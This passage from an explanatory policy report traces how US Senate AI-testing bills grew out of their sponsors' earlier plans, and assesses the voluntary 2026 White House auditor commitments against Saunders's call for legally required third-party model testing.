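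The sponsors' earlier plans explain much more about the bills than Saunders's testimony does. Romney's bill grew out of his group's framework and would almost certainly have looked the same if Saunders had never testified. In 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed testing AI before release, and they had promised a bill before they heard from him. Their plans explain why the two senators were writing a bill on AI testing, though not every change they made between 2023 and 2025.

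### The auditor commitments of 2026

One of Saunders's requests has advanced a little without a new law. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, a set of voluntary commitments described in *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

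Nothing in these announcements links the commitments to Saunders, and many people had called for outside audits in the two years since he testified. The commitments are a step towards the third-party scrutiny he wanted, but an auditor who checks a company's internal controls may never test what its models can do. Such an auditor could have confirmed that OpenAI followed its own procedures in September 2024 without examining whether ProtocolQA was a good enough test to justify rating o1 below High.

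The commitments are also voluntary, but Saunders had asked for a legal requirement. Harris had insisted on the same thing at the hearing, saying that AI laws needed "shalls rather than mays" and that he had watched industry lobbyists in California ask legislators to replace "shall" with "may".
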